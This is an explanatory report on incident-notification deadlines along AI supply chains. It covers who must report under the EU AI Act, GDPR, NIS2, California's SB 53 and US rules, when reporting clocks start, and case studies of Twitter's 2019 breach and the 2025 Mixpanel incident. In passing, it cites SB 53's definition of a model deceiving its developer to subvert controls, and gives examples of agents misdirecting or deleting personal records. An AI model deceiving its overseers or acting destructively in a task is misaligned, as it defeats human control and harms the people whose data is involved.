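# Incident notification deadlines across AI model developers, vendors and deployers

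## Who is in the chain and how a reporting deadline is built

Incident notification means telling a regulator, a customer or the people affected that a product or service has failed in a harmful or dangerous way. Laws on personal data, cybersecurity and, more recently, artificial intelligence set deadlines for these notices, some as short as 24 hours. The deadlines are fairly simple to apply when one company makes a product, runs it and hears the complaints. But with many AI products, one company trains the model, another builds a product on it, a third uses the product, and often a fourth owns the computers it runs on. One company may notice a failure, another may have caused it, and yet another may have to report it.

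*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace supply relationships among about 9,700 organisations. It defines an organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and the recipient as downstream. A company can therefore be upstream of one partner and downstream of another. The search started from 36 large model developers, and coverage is densest around them. The small firms and public bodies at the far end of the chain, where much of the harm would first appear, are probably the least well mapped.

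### One hiring tool and five parties

Suppose, for example, that a bank in the EU buys a tool to help sort job applications from a software company, the vendor. The vendor wrote instructions and an interface around a model developer's general-purpose language model rather than training its own. It accesses the model through a cloud host, which runs the model on its own servers. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished system in its own work. The applicants are the people affected.

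The word "provider" can refer to two companies here. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a provider as whoever places a system or a model on the market under its own name. The developer is the provider of the model, and the vendor is the provider of the screening tool. Data-protection law classifies the companies differently. The bank is the controller because it decides why and how to use the applicants' data, and the vendor is a processor because it handles the data on the bank's behalf.

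Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a company buying model access through a cloud host has a contract with the host but may have none with the model developer. Some companies also hold several roles. OpenAI supplies both the GPT models and the ChatGPT product, while Microsoft built its Copilot on an OpenAI model.

Now suppose the developer releases a new version of its model, the vendor switches to it, and the tool begins to rank older applicants below equally qualified younger ones. The bank's recruiters have the shortlists and may notice a pattern after some weeks, or a rejected applicant may complain, but the recruiters do not know that the model changed. The vendor knows this but cannot see whom the bank interviewed. The host's traffic and error logs look normal because the tool still returns well-formed answers. The developer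 has its own test results and perhaps a few complaints from other customers, and a rejected applicant has only a rejection letter.

Each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before any user's request. *Position is Power* (2025) observes that each organisation can see only the prompts it added itself. Schnurr notes that a company using a model through a programming interface typically cannot access the logs at the model's end. Many hosts and deployers monitor their systems, but according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), they could be unable to see the later effects of AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives confidentiality as the most likely reason that companies don't tell the users below them in the chain what they know about risks.

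AI systems can fail without any single company having made a mistake. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hospital that links four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another monitors patients on the ward afterwards, using that risk score to set its alarm threshold. A routine update that makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients also shifts its scores, so the ward alarm may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The alarm's vendor would find nothing in its own change log to explain the missed patients. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues more generally that companies may be unable to predict how their changes will interact with other companies' components, or to trace a fault to its source.

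### Notice upstream and notice downstream

Sometimes the deployer sees the harm first. Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system must notify the provider of a serious incident before it notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that receives such reports (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). This order makes practical sense because the bank can describe only its own shortlists, while the vendor can check whether its other customers have the same fault.

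A developer that finds the fault first has to send notice downstream. Suppose its security staff discover that an intruder copied stored requests to the model that contained applicants' CVs. The bank can't ask about the theft because it doesn't know it happened. Schnurr distinguishes "push", where the holder of the information sends it unprompted, from "pull", where the company that needs the information requests it. Push suits the first notice of the theft, but it requires the supplier to keep working contacts for all the companies below it. Pull suits the investigation afterwards, when the vendor knows what to ask. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommends that information flow in both directions, with intended uses going down the chain and actual impacts coming back up.

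The law has few rules for these links between companies in the chain. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents and to cooperate with the authorities. Schnurr finds no equivalent duty for the companies to cooperate with each other during an investigation, so a supplier's help depends on what its written agreement covers.

Developers, vendors and deployers also cannot rely on automated monitors to detect incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Monitors would probably miss a skewed shortlist more often than a fault in a cloud service, because each individual answer looks normal.

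### The six parts of a reporting duty

Any duty to report has six parts, and two laws that look alike can differ on all of them: the event that triggers the duty, the degree of awareness that starts the clock, the time allowed, the recipient, the required content and any follow-up reports.

Article 73 is triggered by a "serious incident", which means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The bank's shortlists would probably fall under fundamental rights, because EU law restricts age discrimination in hiring. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition covers only harm that has occurred, not near misses. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, does not always require harm. A model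 that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls can count as a "critical safety incident" if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition.

The clock starts when a company knows enough about an incident to count as aware of it, and each law defines awareness differently. Weeks can pass between a complaint arriving in an unread inbox and the company confirming the incident, and the legal start may fall anywhere in that period.

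The length of the deadline usually depends on severity. Under Article 73, the provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. SB 53 allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The recipients of incident reports vary more than the deadlines do. An Article 73 report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, and an ordinary SB 53 report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. South Korea's general AI statute has no channel for reporting serious incidents. But the country's financial-sector guidelines require financial companies to report to their supervisor at once if an AI incident could grow into a systemic risk, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*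 (2026). A Korean bank would therefore have to report such an incident even if another company built the model, and would do so through a system that predates the AI rules.

The required content is where a company feels its dependence on the others. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary rulebook that model developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act. Its signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists what those reports contain:

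- the start and end dates, the harm and the victims
- the chain of events and the model involved
- what the signatory has done or plans to do, and what it recommends to the AI Office
- a root-cause analysis and any patterns from monitoring after release

A developer can quickly identify the model version but may know almost nothing about the victims, and a deployer has the opposite problem. The Commission's reporting template has fields for the start, end and detection of an incident, but Sidhu and colleagues object that none of these has a formal definition, so the "end" could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. "Detection" is also ambiguous in a chain, because each company detects the failure on a different day.

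Follow-up reports help because a company knows least about an incident when its first report is due. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) summarises the deadlines in NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential and important organisations, as an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, generally, a final report within one month. The Commission takes a similar approach to AI incidents, where the first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the definitive root cause can wait for the final report. A vendor can therefore file on time while its supplier is still investigating.

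### Clocks in series and clocks in parallel

Two reporting periods run in series when the second starts only after the first company notifies the second. If the bank can learn of the stolen CVs only from the vendor, and the vendor only from the developer, the bank's statutory period does not begin until both have sent their notices. Reporting periods run in parallel when each company's period starts from its own knowledge of the event, regardless of what the others do.

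For a serial chain, let *k* be the number of companies that handle the news before it reaches the company that must report. Company *i* takes time *dᵢ* to detect the problem (or to notice the message about it), *aᵢ* to assess it and *pᵢ* to pass it on. The reporting company then has a statutory period *S*. If it uses the whole period, the total delay is

T = (d₁ + a₁ + p₁) + (d₂ + a₂ + p₂) + … + (dₖ + aₖ + pₖ) + S

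If the law treats the last company as aware only once it has examined the message, the total should also include the time that company takes to notice and assess it.

Suppose the developer needs three days to detect the theft, two to assess it and one to write to the vendor. The vendor takes a day to open the message, two to work out which customers it concerns and one to tell the bank. The bank then takes the full three days the law allows to report to the authority. The authority receives the report on day 13, although every company has moved at a tolerable pace and the bank has met its deadline. Halving the statutory period would save a day and a half. If the developer wrote to the bank and the vendor at the same time, the vendor's four days would drop out and the report would arrive on day 9.

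With parallel clocks, each company reports at the time it becomes aware plus its own period, and the first report arrives at the earliest of those times. A slow company no longer holds up the rest. The drawback is several partial accounts of one event, possibly with different dates and causes. Clocks that are legally parallel can still run in sequence, because a developer whose period starts from its own awareness may hear of the harm only when a vendor writes.

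Companies face the same choice when they share other kinds of information. Schnurr compares a bilateral arrangement, in which each supplier deals directly with the provider of the high-risk system, with a sequential one, in which each company passes information to the next under their existing contract. The wording of the AI Act points towards the bilateral arrangement, but Schnurr recommends the sequential one because a provider cannot sign an agreement with suppliers it cannot identify. That argument is good for technical documentation, which can take a week to arrive without much harm, but weaker for urgent incident notices, because every link adds its own *d*, *a* and *p*. Companies could keep the sequential route for documents and add a direct line for emergencies wherever they know of each other.

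### How a company changes role

The formula assumes that everyone knows which company is last in the chain. Under the AI Act that can change without anyone signing a new contract. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which carries the text as amended in 2026, gives three ways in which a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. Contracts may allocate the obligations otherwise.
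2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The new provider takes on the provider's obligations, including the duty to report serious incidents. The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but must still help the new one unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

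Changing a system's purpose is the easiest way to become a provider unintentionally. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool on it that filters job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the chat system itself. In another example, a retailer's HR department takes a high-risk tool for screening outside applicants and uses it to assess existing staff who want promotion. The department feeds the tool performance reviews and attendance data, and adds analysis of video recordings. CERRE thinks this would probably count as a substantial modification if the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, did not anticipate the changes.

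Suppose the bank had done the same. If its staff still think of the bank as a deployer, they will report a serious incident to the vendor and wait. The vendor is no longer the provider of the modified system, so it must cooperate with the bank but does not have to file a provider's report with the authority. The fifteen days can run out while each company believes the other has filed.

Many cases are less clear. The HR department might only lower the shortlist cut-off, using settings that the vendor supplied, or retrain the model on the past year's applications. Recruiters might use a general office assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates, while still ranking them by hand. CERRE leaves these cases open, and in June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on them. The two days that Article 73 allows for reporting a disruption of critical infrastructure are too short to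 settle such a question well. It is more sensible to settle it when the change is made and record in writing who is the provider of which version. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The clocks along such a chain come from the laws below, and contracts between the companies join them up.

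| Law | What it covers |
|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Breaches of personal data |
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Significant cybersecurity incidents at essential and important organisations |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems |
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (EU) | Serious incidents with the most capable models |
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incidents with frontier models |
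| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incidents with frontier models |
| Frontier-model law (Illinois) | Critical safety incidents with frontier models |

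## Deciding when the clock started

Each of these laws starts its clock when a company learns of an incident, however long ago the incident began. In November 2014, Twitter changed its code in a way that could make users' protected posts public, but it didn't hear of the fault until late December 2018. Ireland's Data Protection Commission later fined the company. According to the regulator's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)* (2020), they disputed only a few days of the timing, with Twitter dating its awareness to 7 January 2019 and the regulator dating it to 3 January at the latest.

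### How much a company must know

Two US rules from outside AI law are useful comparisons. One is a health-privacy rule for organisations such as hospitals and their suppliers, and the other is a securities rule for companies with publicly traded shares.

| Law | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The controller is aware of a personal-data breach | 72 hours |
| NIS2 | The organisation is aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for the early warning |
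| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" is aware of a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53, urgent cases | The developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| US health-privacy rule | The organisation knows of a breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence | 60 calendar days |
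| US securities rule | The company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material | 4 business days |

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, considers a controller aware of a breach under the GDPR once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. A company that receives a tip can therefore investigate briefly before its 72 hours begin. It has to start investigating promptly, and if it doesn't act on the tip and the breach turns out to be real, an authority may find that it failed to notify. A company can be aware of a breach without knowing its consequences. If an employee loses an unencrypted USB stick, the company is aware when it notices the loss, even if it never learns whether anyone read the files. The 72 hours include the time the company spends assessing the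 risk to individuals.

The AI Act has two triggers for reporting a serious incident. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. It must also report within a fixed period of becoming aware of the incident, normally fifteen days, even if it is still looking for the cause. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

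It is safer to count the outer limit from the day the provider knows of the harm and has reason to think its system was involved. A serious incident must by definition have led to harm, so a provider could argue that it isn't aware of one until it knows that its system caused the harm. But the outer limit would then have almost no effect.

A provider can also become aware of an incident through a customer's filing. The provider may learn that a customer has reported a severe disruption under NIS2 and that the provider's AI system caused it. If the disruption is irreversible, the provider should also treat it as a serious incident under the AI Act, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released for consultation in September 2025.

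California's SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so a developer might date its discovery to the first alert an engineer saw or to the meeting at which managers agreed what the alert meant. The 24-hour limit starts only when the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk, so it could start on day nine of the 15-day reporting period and expire on day ten. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the same state office, so California may hear of an incident before the developer's stated discovery date.

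The securities rule gives a company more control over when the clock starts, because the company's own decision starts it. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that a company has four business days to file after it determines that an incident is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovery, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the filings, although discovery, decision and filing can still be weeks apart. The law firm Loeb & Loeb reports that a company that voluntarily discloses an incident and later finds it material must file again within four business days of that finding.

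The health-privacy rule gives a company the least control over when the clock starts. The US government's online text of the rule, *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (eCFR, 2009), counts from the first day the organisation would have known of the breach with reasonable diligence. If hospital staff ignore a clear alert for a month, the hospital may have only half of its sixty days left to give notice.

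### When one company's knowledge counts as another's

In the stolen-CV example, the vendor learns of the theft before the bank does. If the vendor's knowledge counts as the bank's, its 72-hour deadline can pass before anyone at the bank knows about the theft.

The EDPB considers a controller aware, in principle, once its processor has informed it. The processor only has to establish that a breach has occurred, not assess the risk to individuals, before telling the controller "without undue delay". The GDPR doesn't set a number of hours for this. On this view, the bank's clock starts only when the vendor informs it, so a slow vendor does not cause the bank to miss its own deadline.

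The Irish regulator qualified that view in the Twitter case. The controller was Twitter International Company in Dublin, and its processor was Twitter Inc., the American company at the head of the same group. A contractor assessed reports that came in through Twitter's bug bounty programme, which lets outsiders report flaws. The Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of Twitter International Company* (2020) gives the sequence:

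| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2018 | The contractor receives the bug report |
| 29 December, a Saturday | The contractor assesses it and sends a ticket to Twitter Inc. |
| 2 January 2019 | Twitter Inc.'s security team opens the ticket |
| 3 January | Twitter Inc.'s lawyers decide it may be a personal-data breach |
| 4 January | Staff open an incident ticket but fail to add the data protection officer |
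| 7 January, 18:00 GMT | The data protection officer hears of it at a weekly meeting |
| 8 January, 18:08 GMT | The Dublin company notifies the regulator |

The Dublin company argued that it had needed only a day. The Data Protection Commission accepted that the company actually became aware on 7 January, but found that it ought to have known by 3 January, when its processor first identified a potential breach. The Commission called this "constructive awareness". If the agreed process for passing on news is ineffective, or the processor doesn't follow it, the controller cannot use the resulting delay as an excuse, even if it happened only once.

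The Data Protection Commission's main argument was that the company's reading would leave a gap. If a controller became aware of a breach only when told, a processor could leave a serious breach unreported for a very long time, and the regulator could take no action against the controller for the late notice. The company objected that the finding imposed strict liability, because it automatically treated a processor's knowledge as the controller's. The Commission denied this, saying that a processor will usually know first and that, as long as the agreed process works, the controller's clock still starts when the processor tells it.

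That distinction is real but fairly narrow, because almost any avoidable silence by a processor could count as a failure of the process. A vendor that takes a day to confirm a theft and then telephones the bank has followed a working process. But if it confirms the theft on Monday and forgets to tell the bank until Thursday, the EDPB's general rule would start the bank's clock on Thursday, while the Irish approach would probably start it on Monday.

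The two Twitter companies belonged to one group and shared computer systems, but the regulator based its reasoning on the duties of controllers in general, so it could also apply to a bank and an unrelated vendor. This is still one national authority's interpretation, and the regulator noted in its decision that the EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on the point.

The US health-privacy rule goes further and treats a hospital as knowing whatever any member of its workforce or any agent knows, or would have known with reasonable diligence. An agent here is broadly someone whose work the hospital has the right to control. *HIPAA Final Rule* quotes the health department's explanation that if a supplier acts as the hospital's agent, the supplier's discovery counts as the hospital's. If the supplier is an independent contractor, the hospital's clock starts when the supplier notifies it.

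A vendor has up to sixty days to tell the hospital about a breach, and the hospital has up to sixty days to tell patients. If the vendor is an independent contractor, patients could wait 120 days without either company exceeding its outer limit, though both must also avoid unreasonable delay. If the vendor is the hospital's agent, the hospital's sixty days start on the day the vendor discovers the breach, so a vendor that takes all sixty leaves the hospital no time to tell patients. The official commentary in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* applies the same test to the vendor's own agents, so a model developer's knowledge might count as the vendor's and then as the hospital's. A hospital that negotiates closer control over its vendor may therefore start its own clock earlier.

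### Whose awareness Article 73 counts

Under the AI Act, a supplier faces the reverse question of whether its customer's knowledge counts as its own, because the deadlines in Article 73 run from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident.

On one reading, the provider's clock starts as soon as either the provider or the deployer learns of the incident (the earliest-awareness reading). On the other, each company's clock starts when that company learns of the incident, and the words about the deployer apply only when the deployer has to make the report itself (the own-awareness reading).

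Suppose the hiring tool's skewed shortlists harm applicants in several EU countries. The incident may count as a "widespread infringement", which has the same two-day limit as a disruption of critical infrastructure. At 10:00 on Tuesday, the bank realises what has happened. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives it 24 hours to inform the vendor, and it writes at 10:00 on Wednesday. Assuming two days means 48 hours, the vendor has 24 hours left if the clock started when the bank became aware, or the full 48 if it started when the vendor itself did. If the bank had waited until Friday to write and its awareness started the clock, the vendor would have missed the deadline before hearing about the incident.

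The earliest-awareness reading has some support in the text. Article 73(1) places the duty on providers, so the limits that follow apply to the provider's report, and counting the deployer's knowledge is the simplest way to give the reference to the deployer some effect. The draft guidance also writes "provider/deployer" when it explains the two-day limit. An authority could also argue, as in the Twitter case, that a deadline is easy to evade if it starts only when a private message arrives.

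But where the same guidance lists all the time limits together, they run only from the provider's awareness. Under the guidance, the provider's obligations also apply to the deployer if the provider does not answer within 24 hours, so a natural reading of "where applicable" is that it refers to this situation. Article 73(5) uses the same phrase for the company that submits an incomplete first report, and there the deployer is plainly the one reporting.

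The comparison with Twitter is also weaker than it looks. A controller chooses its processor and can require an effective process for reporting breaches, whereas a vendor may have hundreds of customers whose internal procedures it can't inspect, so the own-awareness reading is probably better. Authorities have had little occasion to choose between the readings because the rules for high-risk uses do not apply yet. Until an authority chooses, a careful vendor would record when its customer first knew and plan for the shorter period.

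### Counting hours, days and weekends

EU Regulation 1182/71 sets the default rules for counting time under EU legislation. A period in hours excludes the hour in which the event occurs, and a period in days excludes the day of the event. Weekends and public holidays count unless the law refers to working days. If a period in days would end on a weekend or public holiday, it runs to the end of the next working day, but a period in hours is not extended. Any period of two days or more must include at least two working days.

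These rules have some odd results. If a company becomes aware at 16:20 on a Friday, with no public holidays nearby, its limits end as follows:

| Limit | End |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | Saturday, 17:00 |
| 72 hours | Monday, 17:00 |
| 2 days | Tuesday, midnight at the end of the day |
| 10 days | Monday of the second week, midnight at the end of the day |
| 15 days | Monday of the third week, midnight at the end of the day |

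The two-day limit ends later than the 72-hour one because the two days after Friday are Saturday and Sunday, so the period has to extend through Tuesday to include two working days. A lawyer could argue that 72 hours is also a period of "two days or more" and should run into Tuesday too, but that argument is better used to defend a late notice than to plan when to send one. Article 73 still requires an immediate report once the provider has established a likely causal link, so the extra time at the weekend is only an outer limit.

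The same rules give the vendor slightly more time in the Tuesday example. Tuesday does not count, so the two days are Wednesday and Thursday. Even on the earliest-awareness reading, a vendor that hears at 10:00 on Wednesday has 38 hours, until the end of Thursday.

US deadlines need separate treatment because some count calendar days and others count business days. The health-privacy rule counts calendar days, while a four-business-day deadline triggered by a Friday decision ends the following Thursday if there is no holiday. An event can also fall on different dates in different time zones, so companies in a chain should agree on one zone for their logs.

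None of this excuses a delay in becoming aware of an incident. Twitter said its security team left the ticket unread from 29 December to 2 January because three of those four days were a weekend and New Year's Day. The Data Protection Commission rejected this explanation, partly because Twitter's service kept running on those days and its users remained at risk.

### What the records show afterwards

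An authority usually works out when a company became aware of an incident months afterwards, from tickets, messages and forms. Twitter's contractor had labelled the bug "low risk", and the company cited that label to justify waiting over New Year. On 7 January staff raised the incident to "Severity 1", and the notice sent the next day called the potential impact on users "significant". The label helps to explain why nobody hurried, but it also shows that someone had the essential facts nine days before the severity changed and misjudged them.

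The security team made a related distinction on 2 January, when it decided that the bug was not a security issue but might be a privacy issue. A technical severity score doesn't show whether the law requires a report. In the hiring example, a vendor's support desk might file the bank's complaint as "output quality", because the software is working and no one has broken in. If a statistician confirms the age bias three weeks later, an authority will see both the complaint and the label, and may well ask why the vendor needed three weeks to run a simple comparison. If staff also had to fill in a separate "possibly reportable" field, whatever the severity, such a complaint would go to someone who knows the law.

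Twitter made its position worse in its notification form by using "we" for both the Dublin company and Twitter Inc., and by giving a reason for missing the 72-hour limit. The regulator opened its inquiry two weeks later because the form appeared to show a late notice. Twitter later explained that it had an internal target of 72 hours from the moment anyone at Twitter confirmed a breach, and had given the reason because it missed that target. A stricter internal deadline is sensible, but the form should have distinguished it from the legal one.

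The company then had trouble proving its preferred date. A colleague had told the data protection officer about the breach aloud, so there was no record of that moment. As evidence, the company offered calendar invitations and a chat message sent at 19:23 GMT that evening. It also changed its account of the contractor's delay. In January 2019 it called the delay an apparent departure from the agreed process, but in April 2020 it said that the contractor had met its commitments.

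The GDPR requires controllers to document the facts of a breach, its effects and the remedial action. Twitter argued that it had to document only these items, not the timing of notices. The Data Protection Commission disagreed, because the records must allow an authority to check compliance with the whole article, including the 72-hour deadline. Twitter's main incident report did not explain why the news had reached its Dublin office late or how the company had assessed the risk to users. The fine of about €450,000 covered both the late notice and the inadequate records. The US health-privacy rule likewise puts the burden on the organisation to show that it made every required notice.

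A usable record needs little more than a timeline that staff write as events happen. For each company in the chain it should include:

- when the first alert arrived, from whom, and when someone opened it
- each label or severity score, who assigned it and on what evidence, with the old label kept when it changes
- when the company concluded that it had met each law's threshold, with a separate entry for each law
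- when each notice went out and when the recipient confirmed it

The entries for different laws will often have different dates. If the intruder who breached the developer also took the bank's payment records, the bank might become aware of the breach under the GDPR on Monday and, if its shares trade in the US, decide on Thursday that the incident is material. Both dates can be correct, but the bank will need to show what it learned or decided in between.

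## Reporting a personal-data breach that began with a supplier

When an intruder copies applicants' CVs from a supplier's systems, as in the hiring example, the GDPR can require three kinds of notice, each with its own threshold.

| Notice | When it is due | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Processor to controller, Article 33(2) | After any personal-data breach | Without undue delay |
| Controller to authority, Article 33(1) | Unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours |
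| Controller to the people affected, Article 34 | If the breach is likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |

### From the processor to the people affected

The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that the vendor must report every breach to the bank, even if it thinks a breach involving a few CVs is harmless. Article 33(2) of the GDPR sets no deadline in hours, so many companies write one into their contracts.

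The bank's report to the authority must describe the breach and its likely consequences, give the approximate numbers of people and records affected, name a contact, and say what the bank has done or plans to do in response. Most of this has to come from the vendor. But Article 33 lets the bank send the information in phases, so it can file an estimate within 72 hours and correct it later. If it files late, it must give reasons.

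The bank doesn't have to report the breach if harm is unlikely, for example because the thief took only well-encrypted files and the key is safe. It still has to keep a record of the breach.

The bank must also tell the applicants if a second assessment finds that the breach creates a high risk to them. A list of names and work addresses may create some risk but not a high one, whereas CVs that mention a disability or trade-union membership could well create a high risk. The bank's message must explain in plain language what happened, what could follow and whom to contact. The bank doesn't have to send individual messages if encryption made the data unreadable or later action removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. The vendor can send the messages for the bank, but the bank remains responsible for them.

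### How sub-processors add links

The vendor in the example passes applicants' data to a model developer. If the developer handles the data only to serve the vendor's product, it is a sub-processor, a processor that another processor has engaged. A cloud host or a logging service may also be a sub-processor.

Article 33(2) does not mention sub-processors. Read literally, it requires every processor to notify the controller, but a developer with thousands of business customers often does not know which controller a request was made for. Contracts therefore usually require each company to notify its own customer, which then passes the notice on. Under a 2024 version of Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, a customer that is itself a processor agrees to forward Google's incident notices to the controller "promptly and without undue delay".

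Each link in the supply chain adds to the delay before the bank's 72 hours begin. The GDPR makes the vendor liable to the bank for its sub-processor's failures, which helps the bank recover its losses but doesn't mean the bank hears about a breach any sooner. If the agreed notification process breaks down, the bank's 72 hours could start before anyone tells the bank, under the Irish regulator's reasoning in the Twitter case.

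### When the model developer is a controller

A model developer can be a processor for one copy of a prompt and a controller for another, depending on who decides why and how each copy is used. A contract that calls the developer a processor is evidence of its role but doesn't settle it, because under Article 28 a processor that decides the purposes for itself counts as a controller for that processing.

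| What the developer does with the data | Likely role | Whom the GDPR requires it to notify first |
|---|---|---|
| Handles prompts only to return answers to the vendor's product | Processor | The controller, usually through the vendor |
| Keeps logs so that the vendor can find faults | Processor | The controller, usually through the vendor |
| Adapts a model with the bank's data, for the bank alone | Processor | The controller, usually through the vendor |
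| Keeps logs to enforce its own rules against misuse | Probably controller | The authority |
| Reuses prompts to train its general models | Controller | The authority |
| Collects web pages to train its general models | Controller | The authority |
| Runs its own chat product for consumers | Controller | The authority |

Logs kept to detect misuse are the hardest to classify. A developer can argue that it is a processor because its customers want a safe service and have instructed it to look for abuse. But it looks more like a controller if it chose the rules and the storage period, and would keep the logs even if a customer objected.

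If the stolen CVs were in logs that the developer kept for training, the developer has its own 72-hour reporting deadline, which starts when it becomes aware of the breach, and it may have to contact the applicants. The bank may also have to report if the intruder reached the copy that the developer held on the bank's behalf. To work out which reports are due, the developer has to know which data store the intruder opened and why it kept that store. This is difficult to reconstruct in three days without existing records.

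### Which AI failures are personal-data breaches

Under the GDPR, a personal-data breach is a security failure that destroys, loses or changes personal data, whether by accident or unlawfully, or that reveals the data to someone who has no right to see them. Lawyers usually sort breaches into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, any of which can happen without an attacker.

Some AI failures fit the definition easily:

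- A chat service shows one user's conversations to another.
- A vendor leaves a store of prompt logs open to the internet.
- An AI agent with access to a staff mailbox sends a personnel file to the wrong person.
- An agent told to tidy a folder deletes the only copy of some patients' records.

A wrong or biased answer usually isn't a personal-data breach. When the hiring tool ranks older applicants too low, nobody has seen, lost or corrupted their data. The ranking may break other parts of the GDPR, such as the rules on fairness and automated decisions, and may count as a serious incident under the AI Act, but it doesn't start the 72-hour deadline. Nor does a chatbot inventing a criminal record for a real person. The person can demand a correction because the statement is inaccurate personal data, but the chatbot did not disclose a record that anyone held.

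Cases are harder when an output changes or reveals stored data. If an AI note-taker writes the wrong allergy into a patient's file, it has altered personal data. It is arguable whether that is a breach of security, but a hospital would be wise to treat it as one if the error overwrote a correct entry. If a model repeats a private telephone number from its training data, the developer has probably disclosed personal data without authority. The developer could argue that its security worked as designed and that the fault lies in how the model learns, but this argument is weaker if it had promised to filter out such data.

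An outage can also be a breach, because the EDPB counts a temporary loss of access to personal data as one unless it results from planned maintenance. A hospital has to consider reporting an AI system outage if it leaves staff with no other way to reach patients' records, but probably not if the system has only stopped drafting letters.

### The Mixpanel incident of November 2025

Mixpanel, an analytics company, recorded how people used the website where OpenAI's customers manage their accounts for its API, the programming interface to its models. In November 2025 an attacker stole some of these records. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the stolen records may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. The attacker did not get any passwords, prompts or model outputs.

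| Date | Event | Days after 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2025 | Mixpanel detects a campaign of phishing by text message | −1 |
| 9 November | Mixpanel becomes aware that an attacker got into its systems and exported a dataset | 0 |
| No published date | Mixpanel tells OpenAI that it is investigating | Unknown |
| 25 November | Mixpanel gives OpenAI the affected dataset | 16 |
| 26 November | OpenAI publishes a notice and is contacting those affected | 17 |
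| 19 December | OpenAI corrects its description of who was affected | 40 |

The first date comes from Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* and the rest from OpenAI. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can notice phishing messages a day before it learns that one worked. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* dates Mixpanel's public statement to 27 November, 19 days after the company detected the phishing campaign.

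Mixpanel took sixteen days to supply the data to OpenAI, which disclosed the breach publicly a day later. Nobody has published the date of Mixpanel's first message to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it came "shortly after" the discovery, which could mean hours or a week. Mixpanel says only that it "proactively communicated" with all affected customers. Its public terms promise notice without undue delay, though OpenAI may have negotiated different terms.

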